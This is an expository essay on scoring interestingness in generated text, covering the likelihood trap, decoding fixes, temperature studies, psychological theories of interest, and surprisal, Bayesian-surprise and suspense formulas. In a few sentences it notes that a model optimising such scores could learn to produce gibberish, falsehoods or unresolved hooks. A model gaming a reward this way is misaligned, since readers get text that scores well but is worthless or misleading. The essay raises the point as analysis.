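# Interestingness as an objective for text generation: defining it, measuring it and optimising it in place of likelihood

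## What likelihood rewards, and why the most likely text is dull

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to follow a given stretch of text. People generate text with it by using those estimates to pick one word after another. Developers train such models to give high probability to text that people have written, which has worked very well for grammar, fluency and general knowledge, but less well for making text interesting. An interestingness objective is any score for how interesting a text is, used to choose among a model's outputs or to train the model. The case for using one starts with the fact that the text a language model rates as most probable is usually dull, and sometimes hardly text at all.

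### Scoring a sentence

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the text so far. The likelihood of a whole text is the product of these probabilities:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers work with logarithms. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a token with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. The surprisal of a text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. The short sentence below illustrates this with invented round numbers.

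| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 |
| dog | 1/64 | 6 |
| chased | 1/32 | 5 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 |
| ball | 1/8 | 3 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 19 bits, which is a likelihood of about one in 524,000. If the dog chases a bishop instead, and "bishop" has a probability of 1/4096, or 12 bits, the total rises to 28 bits and the sentence becomes 512 times less likely. Most readers would rather hear the rest of that story. But "The dog chased the although." might also total 28 bits, and nobody would want to read on from there.

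Entropy is the average surprisal of the possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities. If four continuations are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, and if one is nearly certain, the entropy is close to zero. The entropy of whole texts is likewise the average surprisal of texts drawn at random according to the model's probabilities.

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. Most people only use models that have also been through post-training, in which developers train the base model further on example answers and then on judgements of which answers are better. After post-training, the model's probabilities no longer estimate how often people write a given piece of text.

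### Matching human text and maximising probability

Likelihood has two quite different jobs in text generation. In training, it is a measure of fit. The developer takes a large body of human text and adjusts the model to lower the total surprisal of that text, which means minimising

L = −Σ log q(y)

where q(y) is the model's probability for a text y and the sum runs over the whole collection. As Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, point out, this amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the collection and the model, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Surprisal grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so the loss is severe on a model that rules out anything people do write. A good score requires some probability for recipes, quarrels, legal notices and bad jokes alike.

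Training does much more to raise the likelihood of good text than to lower the likelihood of bad text. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, describe the training objective as putting recall before precision, meaning that good text gets high likelihood but text with high likelihood need not be good.

One way to generate text is to search for the continuation with the highest probability under the model. Even when the model is accurate, that continuation can be unlike typical human writing. Suppose a weighted coin lands heads six times in ten. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is the more likely result of each toss. Yet a typical run has about 60 heads, and anyone who saw 100 would suspect a trick. Language has a similar structure. The most likely next word is usually a common one, and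 people use common words often, but they do not choose the most likely word at every step. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "I don't know", which is reasonable in most conversations but would make a terrible reply if repeated on every turn.

### The evidence that separated probability from quality

The experiments that established this used models far weaker than today's. The best known, reported in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), used GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released that year. The researchers gave it the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. One was beam search, the standard way to search for probable text. At each step, it extends a fixed number of partial texts by every possible token and keeps only the most probable results. Greedy search does the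 same with a single partial text. Given a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search began a plausible sentence about a study and then repeated the name of a Mexican university until it reached the length limit.

Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal per token, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Human continuations had a perplexity of 12.38. Text produced by beam search had a perplexity of 1.48, so almost every token was predictable. With greedy search, nearly 74% of the passages ended in a phrase repeated three times or more, compared with 0.28% of the human ones. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of another, which explains why the loops do not stop by themselves.

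They rejected the idea that beam search had just failed to find the good text, because human text had a much lower probability per token than the text beam search had already found. A search that found even more probable text would move further away from human writing. When beam search kept 64 or more partial texts, the most probable continuation it found for GPT-2 was to stop at once. Meister and colleagues cite an earlier finding from machine translation that the most probable translation of a sentence is often the empty string.

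Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that the cause lies in language itself. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation avoid stating the obvious, and a text in which every word is as predictable as possible contains little that isn't obvious. They therefore predicted that larger models trained on the same word-by-word objective were unlikely to solve the problem.

The earlier experiment looked mostly at the extremes, while Zhang and colleagues measured the range in between. They took 100 sentences that GPT-2 had scored, spread over a wide range of likelihoods, and had 146 crowdworkers rate them as continuations of a given text, from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell. The paper calls this fall the likelihood trap. For a prompt about a company that had changed its phone menu to push customers towards email,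 a continuation with a log-likelihood of −229 was a string of garbled names, one at −86 was a sensible sentence about leaving a message, and one at −23 repeated the prompt.

What they did next is less often told, and it matters more for anyone who hopes to turn likelihood into a score for quality. If ratings rise up to a known point, one could discard everything beyond that point and favour the most likely of what remains. Zhang and colleagues built exactly this, under the name selective sampling, and it did consistently worse than the ordinary methods they compared it with. One reason was that a single cut-off did not suit every prompt. Another came out of a separate test, in which raters compared pairs of continuations with the same total likelihood. They clearly preferred those from a mild form of word-by-word sampling to those drawn straight from the model. Two texts can have the same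 likelihood and differ in quality, so no rule about the total can be the whole answer. (Agreement between raters in this study was low, with a kappa of about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The trend is believable, the exact turning point less so.)

Meister and colleagues proposed the expected information hypothesis, which offers a possible explanation for the turning point. A text's information content is its total surprisal, I(y) = −log q(y), and the average of this over the model's texts is the entropy, H(q). Under the hypothesis, text that people perceive as human-like has an information content close to the entropy, between H − ε and H + ε for some modest ε. Text below this range gives the reader little information, and text above it is hard to process. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which carries about 74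 bits, while the average sequence carries 97.

To test it, they adapted a version of GPT-2 to stories written from prompts, generated stories by several methods, and had five annotators rate the fluency and naturalness of each. The information content of human stories and the best-rated machine stories clustered around the model's entropy, while that of the worst-rated ones mostly fell well below it. Stories within one standard deviation of the entropy were rated significantly higher than those outside that range.

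This is decent evidence for a limited claim, though Meister and colleagues call it preliminary. They treat being human-like as necessary but not sufficient for quality, and fluency and naturalness are quite different from interestingness. In addition, the band's width comes from the spread of the model's own random samples, so a large share of them will fall inside it whether or not they are good. The bishop and the "although" of the earlier example would either both fall inside the band or both fall outside it.

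### The first repairs

Some fixes keep the same model but change how the next token is chosen. Drawing at random from the model's full distribution avoids loops, but in the GPT-2 experiment the resulting text often made no sense and had a perplexity of 22.73, nearly twice the human figure. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are picked fairly often. Two methods cut off this tail. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, so the set is small when the next word is nearly certain and large when many words would fit. With p at 0.95, the perplexity was 13.13 and only 0.36% of passages ended in a loop, both close to human text. Top-k sampling could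 get about as close, but only with k in the hundreds, where they saw signs of incoherence. Zhang and colleagues later used over 38,000 ratings to compare such methods at equal levels of diversity. The methods differed little when diversity was high, and nucleus sampling did best when it was low.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, thought this was treating the symptom. If the model's probabilities for repetitive text are wrong, they argued, the training objective should change. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty to the usual loss at each step:

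loss = −log p(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over a set of unwanted tokens c, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The set contains every token that has already appeared in the passage, except the correct next one. The term log(1 − p(c)) is near zero when the model gives c little probability and falls steeply as p(c) approaches 1, so the penalty is large when the model gives a high probability to a repeat that does not come. In a further stage, the model writes its own continuations, and the loss penalises each token that belongs to a repeated phrase.

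The method cut the share of duplicate four-word sequences from 52% to 1.3% in a model trained on Wikipedia articles and decoded with beam search, compared with 0.6% in human text. Perplexity on held-out articles rose slightly. Crowdworkers preferred its continuations to those of the ordinary model 82% of the time. They preferred them to continuations from nucleus sampling 59% of the time, which was not statistically significant, although a small group of language researchers showed a clearer preference.

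The penalty has a side effect. With α at 1 and a single unwanted token, once the model gives that token more than half of the probability, the update raises the probability of every other token, sensible or not. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) gives this as its main criticism of the token-level version of the loss. Researchers also disagree about why the method works. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that repetition in a model's output correlates with repetition in its training data, and that hiding repeated words from the model during training sharply reduces repetition in the output. They argue that unlikelihood training helps because it too penalises the repetitions in the data, and that the likelihood objective is less to blame than Welleck and colleagues supposed. The question is still open.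 *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that transcribe documents, still treats endless loops as a current problem with no single root cause.

### Why turning up the temperature does not help

The most popular remedy for dull output is a setting called temperature. It divides the model's raw scores zᵢ by a number t before converting them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / t)

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution towards the most probable words, and a temperature above 1 flattens it. In the invented example, "ball" was 512 times as probable as "bishop"; at a temperature of 2 it is only about 23 times as probable. But "although" gains exactly as much as "bishop" does, and at most points in a sentence there are far more words like "although" than like "bishop".

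Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, tested the remedy on readers. They prompted Llama 2-Chat 70B, a post-trained model, with only an instruction to write a story, and sampled at seven temperatures from practically 0 to 2. Thirty-six people each read five of the 31 resulting stories. The readers rated each story's novelty and typicality against the model's most predictable story. They rated each story on its own for cohesion (whether the sentences hang together) and coherence (whether one can follow it).

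Novelty rose weakly with temperature, by 0.31 points on a five-point scale for each full unit, while coherence fell by 0.24 points. Over the whole temperature range, this amounts to a gain of roughly 0.6 points in novelty and a loss of about half a point in coherence. Temperature had no significant effect on typicality or cohesion. A separate analysis of 100 stories at each temperature found that high-temperature samples covered much the same range of stories as low-temperature ones, although unusual stories turned up sooner at higher temperatures.

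The study was small, with one prompt, one model and at most five stories per temperature. It also sampled only from the 50 most probable tokens, which may have reduced the effect of high temperatures. But newer work on stronger models points the same way. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) used successive versions of OLMo 3, whose developers publish the model at each stage of post-training. For each story, it compared two others and counted how often the one with the more similar plot was by the same model. For the version trained only on example answers, the rate fell from 99% to 77% as temperature rose from 0.2 to 1. Temperature made little difference for the versions trained further on preferences and by reinforcement learning. The threshold in nucleus sampling had no consistent effect on any version.

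Post-training seems to cause much of the dullness in current assistants' writing. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that stories from instruction-tuned models varied substantially less in meaning than stories from their base models, and that the drop generally grew with model size. Readers' preference for familiar text probably contributes, through the judgements used in post-training. The dullness of current assistants is therefore only partly the kind that Holtzman and colleagues described, because their text seldom gets stuck in loops but keeps returning to the same few stories.

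Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, explain why adjusting these settings cannot fix that. They examined 14 models and found two faults in the probabilities. First, the models put too much probability on a handful of acceptable continuations. GPT-5.5, for example, kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. Second, acceptable and unacceptable tokens are mixed together further down the ranking, so a higher temperature makes both more likely, and any cut-off either loses good options or lets in bad ones. These losses compound. If keeping the text sensible means losing a tenth of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of them can still be reached at the end. Larger models did slightly better, but not by enough to remove the trade-off. Holtzman and colleagues had predicted more or less the same for a different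 fault.

Correcting the probabilities would not necessarily make generated text interesting. The target is the perplexity of human text for nucleus sampling, its rate of repetition for unlikelihood training, and its average surprisal for the expected information hypothesis. All three take ordinary human writing as the standard, and much of it is boring. Holtzman and colleagues, for example, used a review of a computer power supply as the human text when they plotted the rise and fall of its probability beside the flat line of beam search. The review would pass all three tests, but none of them measures whether it is worth reading.

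## Deciding what "interesting" should mean

The review may be very interesting to somebody about to buy that power supply, because interest depends on the reader as well as the text. Before measuring anything, a developer must therefore decide whose interest counts, what that reader already knows, and whether to judge a sentence, a story or a set of stories. The developer must also decide whether to ask about interest during reading or afterwards, and whether to keep it apart from enjoyment, quality and creativity. Psychologists and sociologists have studied interest for more than fifty years, and their accounts differ partly because they made these choices differently.

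### The reader and what the reader believes

Schiefele (1992) separates individual interest, a lasting preference for certain topics or activities, from situational interest, a passing state aroused by something in the situation. Individual interest is why a keen angler will finish a dull article about trout. If a developer ignores this distinction, the ratings will partly reflect which topics the raters like, and a model could raise its score by changing the subject instead of writing better. In a related objection, Hidi and Baird (1986) argued that research on stories had dealt only with interest that comes from what readers know, and had left out interest that comes from what they value.

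In *That's Interesting!* (1971), the sociologist Murray Davis examined well-known social theories and concluded that an interesting claim denies something its audience takes for granted. He found that the theories could all be put in the form "what seems to be X is in reality non-X", and he sorted them into twelve types. Émile Durkheim, for example, argued that suicide, which seems to be an individual matter, is more importantly a process characteristic of a society.

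On this account, a claim can fail to be interesting in three ways. If it confirms what the audience believes, they find it obvious. If it touches none of their beliefs, they find it irrelevant. If it denies everything they believe about the subject, as a claim that social factors have no effect on behaviour would, they find it absurd. Davis added that denying a belief must also matter to something the audience does, or they will ask why they should care.

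The same claim can therefore interest one audience and bore another. Davis pointed out that experts' shared beliefs often began as denials of common sense. A claim that overturns one of those beliefs may excite experts but tell everyone else what they already thought. A measure based on this account would need a list of the intended readers' beliefs and a way to check which ones a text contradicts.

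Davis counted a theory as interesting if it had circulated widely, then looked for what such theories had in common. He did not look for forgotten theories that also denied an assumption, so we can't tell from his essay how often denial works. He also limited himself to claims about the social world, and only speculated about paintings and people. A story can break a reader's expectations, but it seldom makes a claim of this kind. Davis thought that a theory's truth had very little to do with its impact. That may be right about famous sociologists, but it is a hazard for anyone training a language model, because the easiest way to deny what readers believe is to say something false.

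### How much novelty a reader wants

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed a simpler theory, in which novelty and complexity raise arousal and people prefer a moderate level of it. Preference should therefore rise with complexity up to some point and then fall, in an inverted U. The likelihood trap has the same shape. The curve is an attractive basis for a measure because it needs only a complexity score and a target value.

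Experiments have not consistently supported the well-known inverted-U curve. *Liking versus Complexity* describes studies that varied complexity systematically and sometimes found that preference rose with complexity, fell with it or followed an upright U. One proposed explanation is that different studies varied different kinds of complexity. *Examining Complexity across Domains* reports that many of the contrary results, for both pictures and music, showed a straight line or no clear relationship. *The association between liking, learning and creativity in music* still describes the curve's universality as debated.

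The most serious problem for a measure is that the theory doesn't say where the peak is. *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings for automated complexity, familiarity, beauty* attributes the theory's poor predictive validity to this. If the peak can fall anywhere, a rising line can be read as the left half of the curve and a falling line as the right half, so the theory rules out very little. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with their cut-off on likelihood. Also, most of this research measured how much people liked pictures or music, which is different from whether a text interested them.

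Paul Silvia, also a psychologist, replaced the single scale with two judgements. As Dukes (2024) summarises his account, people become interested in something when they find it new or complex and feel able to cope with it. For a text, coping mostly means understanding. This would explain why an inverted U appears in some studies and why its peak is so hard to find. As a text becomes more complex, it offers more that is new, but at some point the reader can no longer follow it, and that point depends on what the reader knows.

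The account also separates interest from confusion. *Interest and confusion* (2022), a study of metaphorical sentences, started from the hypothesis that novelty and complexity would increase both, while feeling able to cope would increase interest and reduce confusion. A reader can make sense of the dog that chased a bishop, but not of the dog that chased "the although".

In one of Silvia's experiments, people found a difficult abstract poem more interesting when they had a hint that helped them understand it. Everyone read the same poem, so a score computed from its words alone would not have changed with the hint. In separate experiments with calming and disturbing paintings, viewers' ratings of novelty and complexity predicted their interest, and so did the time they spent looking.

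*What makes something interesting* (Casnocha, 2010) quotes Silvia's lesson for writers, which is that the largest predictors of a text's interest fall into two clusters. One contains novelty, vividness, complexity and surprise, and the other contains coherence, concreteness and ease of processing. A measure based on this account needs a score for each cluster, though learning progress, the improvement in a reader's or model's predictions after reading, is an attempt to capture both in one number. Such a measure also inherits a weakness from the account, which depends on readers feeling that they understand, a feeling that confident nonsense can also produce.

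### Events, whole stories and the time of asking

Programs for understanding stories drew far too many inferences, so in 1979 the artificial intelligence researcher Schank proposed that they concentrate on interesting events. He considered some events, such as death, sex and violence, always interesting. Others depend on context. Undressing, for example, is interesting in public but not in private. This suggests we could easily score a story by rating each event and adding up the ratings.

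In *Interestingness and Memory for Stories*, Black, Shwartz and Lehnert tested how such events affect what readers remember. They wrote four stories of 20 events each and replaced none, three, six or nine dull events with interesting ones. In a story about a trip to the library, for instance, Mary passes either a friend or a prostitute on the way. Two stories followed a familiar routine, such as eating at a restaurant, and two did not. Thirty-two people read the stories and tried to recall them 15 minutes later. The table gives the percentage of each story that they remembered.

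| Interesting events | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story with a familiar routine | 65 | 51 | 52 | 56 |
| Story without one | 53 | 59 | 49 | 42 |

In the stories without a routine, three interesting events improved recall, but more than three reduced it. Black and colleagues explained this by limited attention, since too many striking events competed for it. In the stories with a routine, they argued, the added events disrupted an order that readers already knew. A second experiment used three events, either spread out or placed together. Without a routine, recall was 55% when the events were spread out and 46% when they were together. With a routine, it was 58% when they were spread out and 64% when they were together.

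This evidence is weak because only eight people read each version, the paper gives no significance tests, and the large drop from zero to three events in the routine stories did not reappear in the second experiment. Memory is also a doubtful measure of interest. In *The effects of text-based interest on attention and recall*, McDaniel, Finstad and colleagues found no overall difference in recall between more and less interesting stories. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a story is as interesting as the sum of its events.

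Walter Kintsch, a psychologist of reading, proposed in 1980 that interest depends on the reader's prior knowledge, on how predictable the text is, and on what he called postdictability, meaning whether the text as a whole makes sense. The solution of a good detective story, for example, is hard to predict but makes sense afterwards. Readers can judge postdictability only once they reach the end, yet later experiments found that their interest rose when a story gave contradictory outcomes or made them guess what would happen, before they had fully understood the story.

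I suspect both findings are right about different moments.

The interest that keeps someone reading differs from the interest they report after finishing, and a developer has to choose which to measure. A model rewarded only for keeping people reading could learn to raise questions it never answers.

Measures taken during reading are also hard to interpret. People looked longer at paintings that interested them, but McDaniel and colleagues found that more interesting stories took less attention to understand, so a long pause over a paragraph may mean that the reader is fascinated or that it is badly written.

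### Interest beside enjoyment, quality and creativity

In the experiments with paintings, interest and pleasantness were unrelated, and viewers found the disturbing pictures highly interesting. However, *Less is more*, a study of visual preference, notes that ratings of interest and of visual pleasure tend to be highly correlated. The choice of pictures may explain the difference, since a set with few unpleasant pictures has few that could be interesting but unpleasant. Much good fiction is unpleasant in places, so a developer who wants interesting text should ask readers directly how interesting it is. Ratings of quality are not a substitute either, because a clumsy eyewitness account of a shipwreck can be more gripping than a polished essay.

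The standard definition of creativity requires an idea to be both original and effective or, in other common wordings, novel and valuable. Novelty alone is not enough because it is easy to achieve; a random string of letters is almost certainly new. Simonton (2015), a psychologist, argues that "novelty" conflates originality and surprise, and prefers three criteria: originality, utility and surprise. He also asks how to scale the criteria, how to combine them and who should judge, and these questions apply equally to interestingness. For example, a random string that scores 1 for novelty and 0 for value gets 0.5 overall if the scores are averaged, but 0 if they are multiplied.

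Even a good measure of creativity would not measure interest. An improved door hinge can be original and useful but bore nearly everyone, and an old ghost story can interest a child who has never heard it.

### What people and models find interesting in mathematics

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, compared people's judgements of interest with those of language models. They recruited 63 people online to rate competition problems for school students. Each person thought about a problem for at least a minute, rated its interest and difficulty from 0 to 100, and gave reasons. The 18 problems included altered versions of some of the competition problems and two controls, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?" Twelve models rated the same problems, usually 20 times each.

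Models and humans agreed fairly well on average ratings. The squared correlation between a model's averages and the human averages ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, compared with 0.72 between two random halves of the human raters. The best models therefore matched the human averages about as closely as one half of the raters matched the other. But there were only 18 problems, and in a set that small, an item as plainly dull as 28 + 13 can raise the correlation considerably.

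The models did much worse at matching the spread of human opinion. Mishra and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how many points the ratings in one group would have to move, on average, to match those in the other. The distance between two halves of the human raters was 9.5. Mistral 7B, a small model, was 12.4 from the human ratings, and the other eleven models were between 15.6 and 21.9. Mistral 7B's advantage depended on random sampling, because its distance rose to 19.0 when the temperature fell from 1 to 0.3. The pooled ratings of four models were as close to the human ratings as the two human halves were to each other.

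Ratings of interest and difficulty were also more closely correlated for most models than for people. The squared correlation averaged 0.47 for individual participants, but was 0.9 or more for four of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some of this gap may arise because one person's ratings are noisier than a model's averaged ratings. Even so, a developer who asked such a model for interesting problems might mostly get hard ones.

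The researchers also surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad about 11 possible criteria for an interesting problem. The left column below paraphrases the criteria, and the right column roughly adapts them to fiction, which the study did not attempt.

| A mathematics problem is interesting if... | Possible counterpart in a story |
|---|---|
| the result connects to other interesting areas | it bears on something the reader cares about |
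| the proof needs new ideas | it contains an idea the reader has not met |
| its ideas may help with other problems | the reader can use its ideas elsewhere |
| the solution is elegant | the ending settles a lot with little |
| the result is surprising | events take an unexpected turn |
| the statement is simple and elegant | one sentence can convey the premise |
| it has several very different solutions | more than one interpretation holds up |
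| it is unlike problems seen before | it is unlike stories the reader knows |
| trying examples builds intuition | the reader can guess ahead |
| the solution needs no advanced techniques | the reader needs no special knowledge |
| the statement is natural | the situation does not feel contrived |

For each criterion, the competitors' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important", while most models gave only one or two different answers when asked 50 times. This is not very surprising, since asking a model 50 times is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking 50 people, but it matters to anyone who wants to use a model in place of a panel of readers. The competitors' three most common reasons for finding particular problems interesting were a simple and elegant statement, a solution without sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution; surprise was not among them.

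This study's warnings apply to prose better than its numbers do. A judge model, a general language model that a developer uses to rate texts, could match readers' average opinion of stories while missing how much they disagree, or could wrongly rate dense writing as interesting. The numbers apply less well because a mathematics problem is short and has an answer, and none of the 11 criteria concerns character, mood or voice. The online study also asked people to take part only if they found mathematics problems interesting, so its raters had a shared taste, which readers of a random story may lack.

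The results did not carry over reliably even within mathematics. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 problems, removed 12 invalid ones, and asked 30 new participants to rate 24 of the rest. Problems from all three models received similar average ratings, about 59 to 63. The models that best matched people's ratings of human-written problems did not match them significantly better than other models on the new problems. The highest correlation between any model's ratings and people's was 0.34, which was not statistically significant. A judge that works on human-written stories would therefore need a separate test on generated ones.

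### Three specifications for two openings

Suppose a developer has to choose between two invented story openings.

**A.** The mayor came back from lunch a smaller mayor. Nobody in the office mentioned it, and by four o'clock the ducks had his signature.

**B.** Every autumn my grandmother robbed her own shop. She took forty pounds from the till, broke the same small window and rang the village constable, who had been lonely since his wife died.

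The table applies three specifications to them, with invented but plausible scores.

| Reader | Unit | Time | Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any adult | Each event | While reading | Count the events the reader did not expect | 3 | 2 |
| Any adult | The opening | Just after reading | Novelty (1–5) × felt understanding (1–5) | 5 × 2 = 10 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| An editor with nine stories about kindly frauds | The set of ten | After reading all ten | Difference from the most similar of the nine (1–5) | 5 | 1 |

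The first rule favours A, where the shrinking, the silence and the ducks are all surprising. In B, only the grandmother's robbery of her own shop and the call to the constable are surprising. The second rule favours B, because the reader can see why the grandmother does it. In Davis's terms, B denies one assumption, that people rob shops for the money, and leaves the rest of the village as it was. If the developer added the ratings instead of multiplying them, the openings would tie at 7.

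The third rule puts A ahead again, although neither opening has changed. If the editor's nine stories had been about shrinking officials, the rule would have put the opening about the grandmother ahead.

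## Computing interest from a model's predictions

A person had to count the unexpected events in those two openings and judge how well a reader would understand them. A language model can supply some of these numbers automatically, because it assigns a probability to any text it is given. Researchers have used these probabilities to build several formulas for interest, with the model in place of the reader. Each formula captures part of what readers want, but each can also give a high score to a text that nobody would finish.

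### Surprisal, high or middling

The simplest score is a text's average surprisal per token:

S(x) = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Repeated phrases and stock expressions get low scores, as they should, but random letters get the highest, so a model trained to raise this score would learn to produce gibberish. No model can average less than log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits per letter, on letters drawn uniformly at random from an alphabet of 26. The human-written web pages in the GPT-2 experiment averaged only about 3.6 bits per token, and a token usually covers several letters.

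*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes two bored viewers. One sits in the dark, where the view soon becomes perfectly predictable. The other watches a screen of white noise, where every frame is unpredictable and always will be. The second viewer is bored despite receiving a great deal of information by the usual definition.

An obvious repair is to reward surprisal near some target s*, such as the average for stories that readers have admired:

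score(x) = −|S(x) − s*|

This formula expresses the inverted U, and at least one system that searches for good stories uses a peak of this kind. It rules out both the repeated phrase and the random letters. However, very different texts can share an average, just as they can share a total likelihood. Suppose the target is 3.6 bits per token, a repeated phrase averages 0.1 and random letters average 12. A text made of about 30% random letters and 70% repeated phrase would then score near the maximum. Scrambled prose can do the same less obviously. If a routine report averages 2.5 bits per token, swapping a few of its words around will raise the average, and at some point the damaged report will get a perfect score.

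Schmidhuber also objects that the best level of predictability changes as the listener learns. Earlier theories of art looked for an ideal ratio of expected to unexpected information, but he argues that no objective ratio is needed. A song that a listener has just heard ten times in a row is too predictable, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality may seem arbitrary. The best choice lies between them, but it will bore the same listener once they know it.

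### Changes of belief

A viewer of white noise never predicts the next frame but also learns nothing from it about anything else. Bayesian surprise measures what a reader learns, by comparing the reader's beliefs after reading x with their beliefs before:

D = Σ P(h | x) log₂ [P(h | x) / P(h)]

The sum runs over hypotheses h. P(h) is the probability the reader gave a hypothesis before reading, and P(h | x) is the probability afterwards. D is the KL divergence between the two sets of beliefs. Schmidhuber dates the use of this divergence as a reward for curious machines to 1995. Baldi and Itti named it in 2005, when they showed that it explained some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches.

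If the hypotheses concern the plot of a story, a string of random letters doesn't change their probabilities and scores zero. If they include every possible string of letters, seeing the string makes one very unlikely hypothesis certain. D then equals the string's surprisal, so random letters again score highest. The score therefore depends on which hypotheses the developer chooses. A telephone directory would change a reader's beliefs about thousands of numbers, and a convincing lie would change beliefs as effectively as the truth.

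It is hard to list the hypotheses for most fiction. Detective stories are an exception, because the reader wants to know who committed the crime and each suspect the author has introduced is a hypothesis.

### Suspense and surprise

Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, started from an economic puzzle: people follow sport and foreign news even when they have no decision to make about either. Their proposal is that people enjoy the movement of their own beliefs. Let μₜ(θ) be the probability that the audience gives to an outcome θ at time t. In the simplest version of the model:

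surpriseₜ = √ Σ (μₜ(θ) − μₜ₋₁(θ))²

suspenseₜ = √ Eₜ[ Σ (μₜ₊₁(θ) − μₜ(θ))² ]

Surprise is how far beliefs have just moved, and suspense is how far they are expected to move next, where Eₜ is the average over what might happen next. Ely and colleagues illustrate this with two tennis semi-finals from the 2011 US Open. Federer held match points against Djoković and lost, so the estimated chance of each man winning swung widely. Nadal led Murray from the outset, and the estimates moved much less.

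The audience in this model updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, which restricts what an author can do. The average of the beliefs a reader might hold tomorrow must equal the belief they hold today. A reader who knew they would suspect the cook more tomorrow would already suspect the cook more now. If most chapters slightly raise the reader's suspicion of the cook, there must also be a small chance that a chapter lowers it a lot.

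Ely and colleagues found that, under this restriction, an author maximises suspense by keeping it constant throughout, holding back the full answer until the end, and making reversals rarer but larger as the story goes on. *An economic model of the mystery novel, and are sports suspense-optimal?* (2015), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes their application of this to a murder mystery. At any point, the evidence suggests that the accused is guilty or innocent, and each chapter has some chance of a twist that reverses that impression. Under their plan for maximising surprise, beliefs in a long story move only slightly at each step, and the answer may come out before the end.

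Li, Bramley and Gureckis (2019) tested the definition of suspense in *The critical moment is coming*, using a card game based on Blackjack that let them create many different patterns of suspense. People's reports of suspense followed the expected variation in their future beliefs better than they followed rival measures, including measures of their current uncertainty. The journal version, *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021), also supports the definition. Card games are an easy case, though, because everyone agrees on what the question is and a researcher can calculate the odds.

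Neither formula measures whether the answer to a mystery makes sense, so a story in which the inspector draws the murderer's name from a hat would score highly on both. If readers know that the draw is coming, suspense is high, and their beliefs change a lot when the inspector reads out the name.

### Three suspects

The table below follows an invented reader through a short mystery. The reader starts by giving the nephew a probability of 1/2 of being guilty, and the cook and the vicar 1/4 each. In chapter one, a parrot flies in through the window. The reader had given this a probability of 1/1,024, whoever was guilty. In chapter two, muddy boots turn up in the nephew's wardrobe. The reader had given this a probability of 3/8 if the nephew was guilty and 1/8 if someone else was, or 1/4 overall. In chapter three, the detective proves that the vicar did it.

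| Event | Surprisal (bits) | Nephew | Cook | Vicar | Bayesian surprise (bits) | Ely's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | – | – |
| Parrot | 10 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Boots | 2 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Proof | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.16 |

The Bayesian surprise of the boots, for example, is ¾ log₂(¾ ÷ ½) + 2 × ⅛ log₂(⅛ ÷ ¼) = 0.44 − 0.25 = 0.19 bits. The parrot has by far the highest surprisal but gives the reader no information about the murder.

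Suspense depends on what the reader expects from the next chapter. Just before the proof, two readers may be equally unsure who did it, but suspense is 0.64 for the one who knows the next chapter will name the culprit and zero for the one who expects a chapter about the garden.

The boots score above zero on both measures of belief, even though they push the reader away from the truth. In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2026) criticise change-of-belief scores in general for crediting a story twice, once when a false trail misleads the reader and again when the truth comes out.

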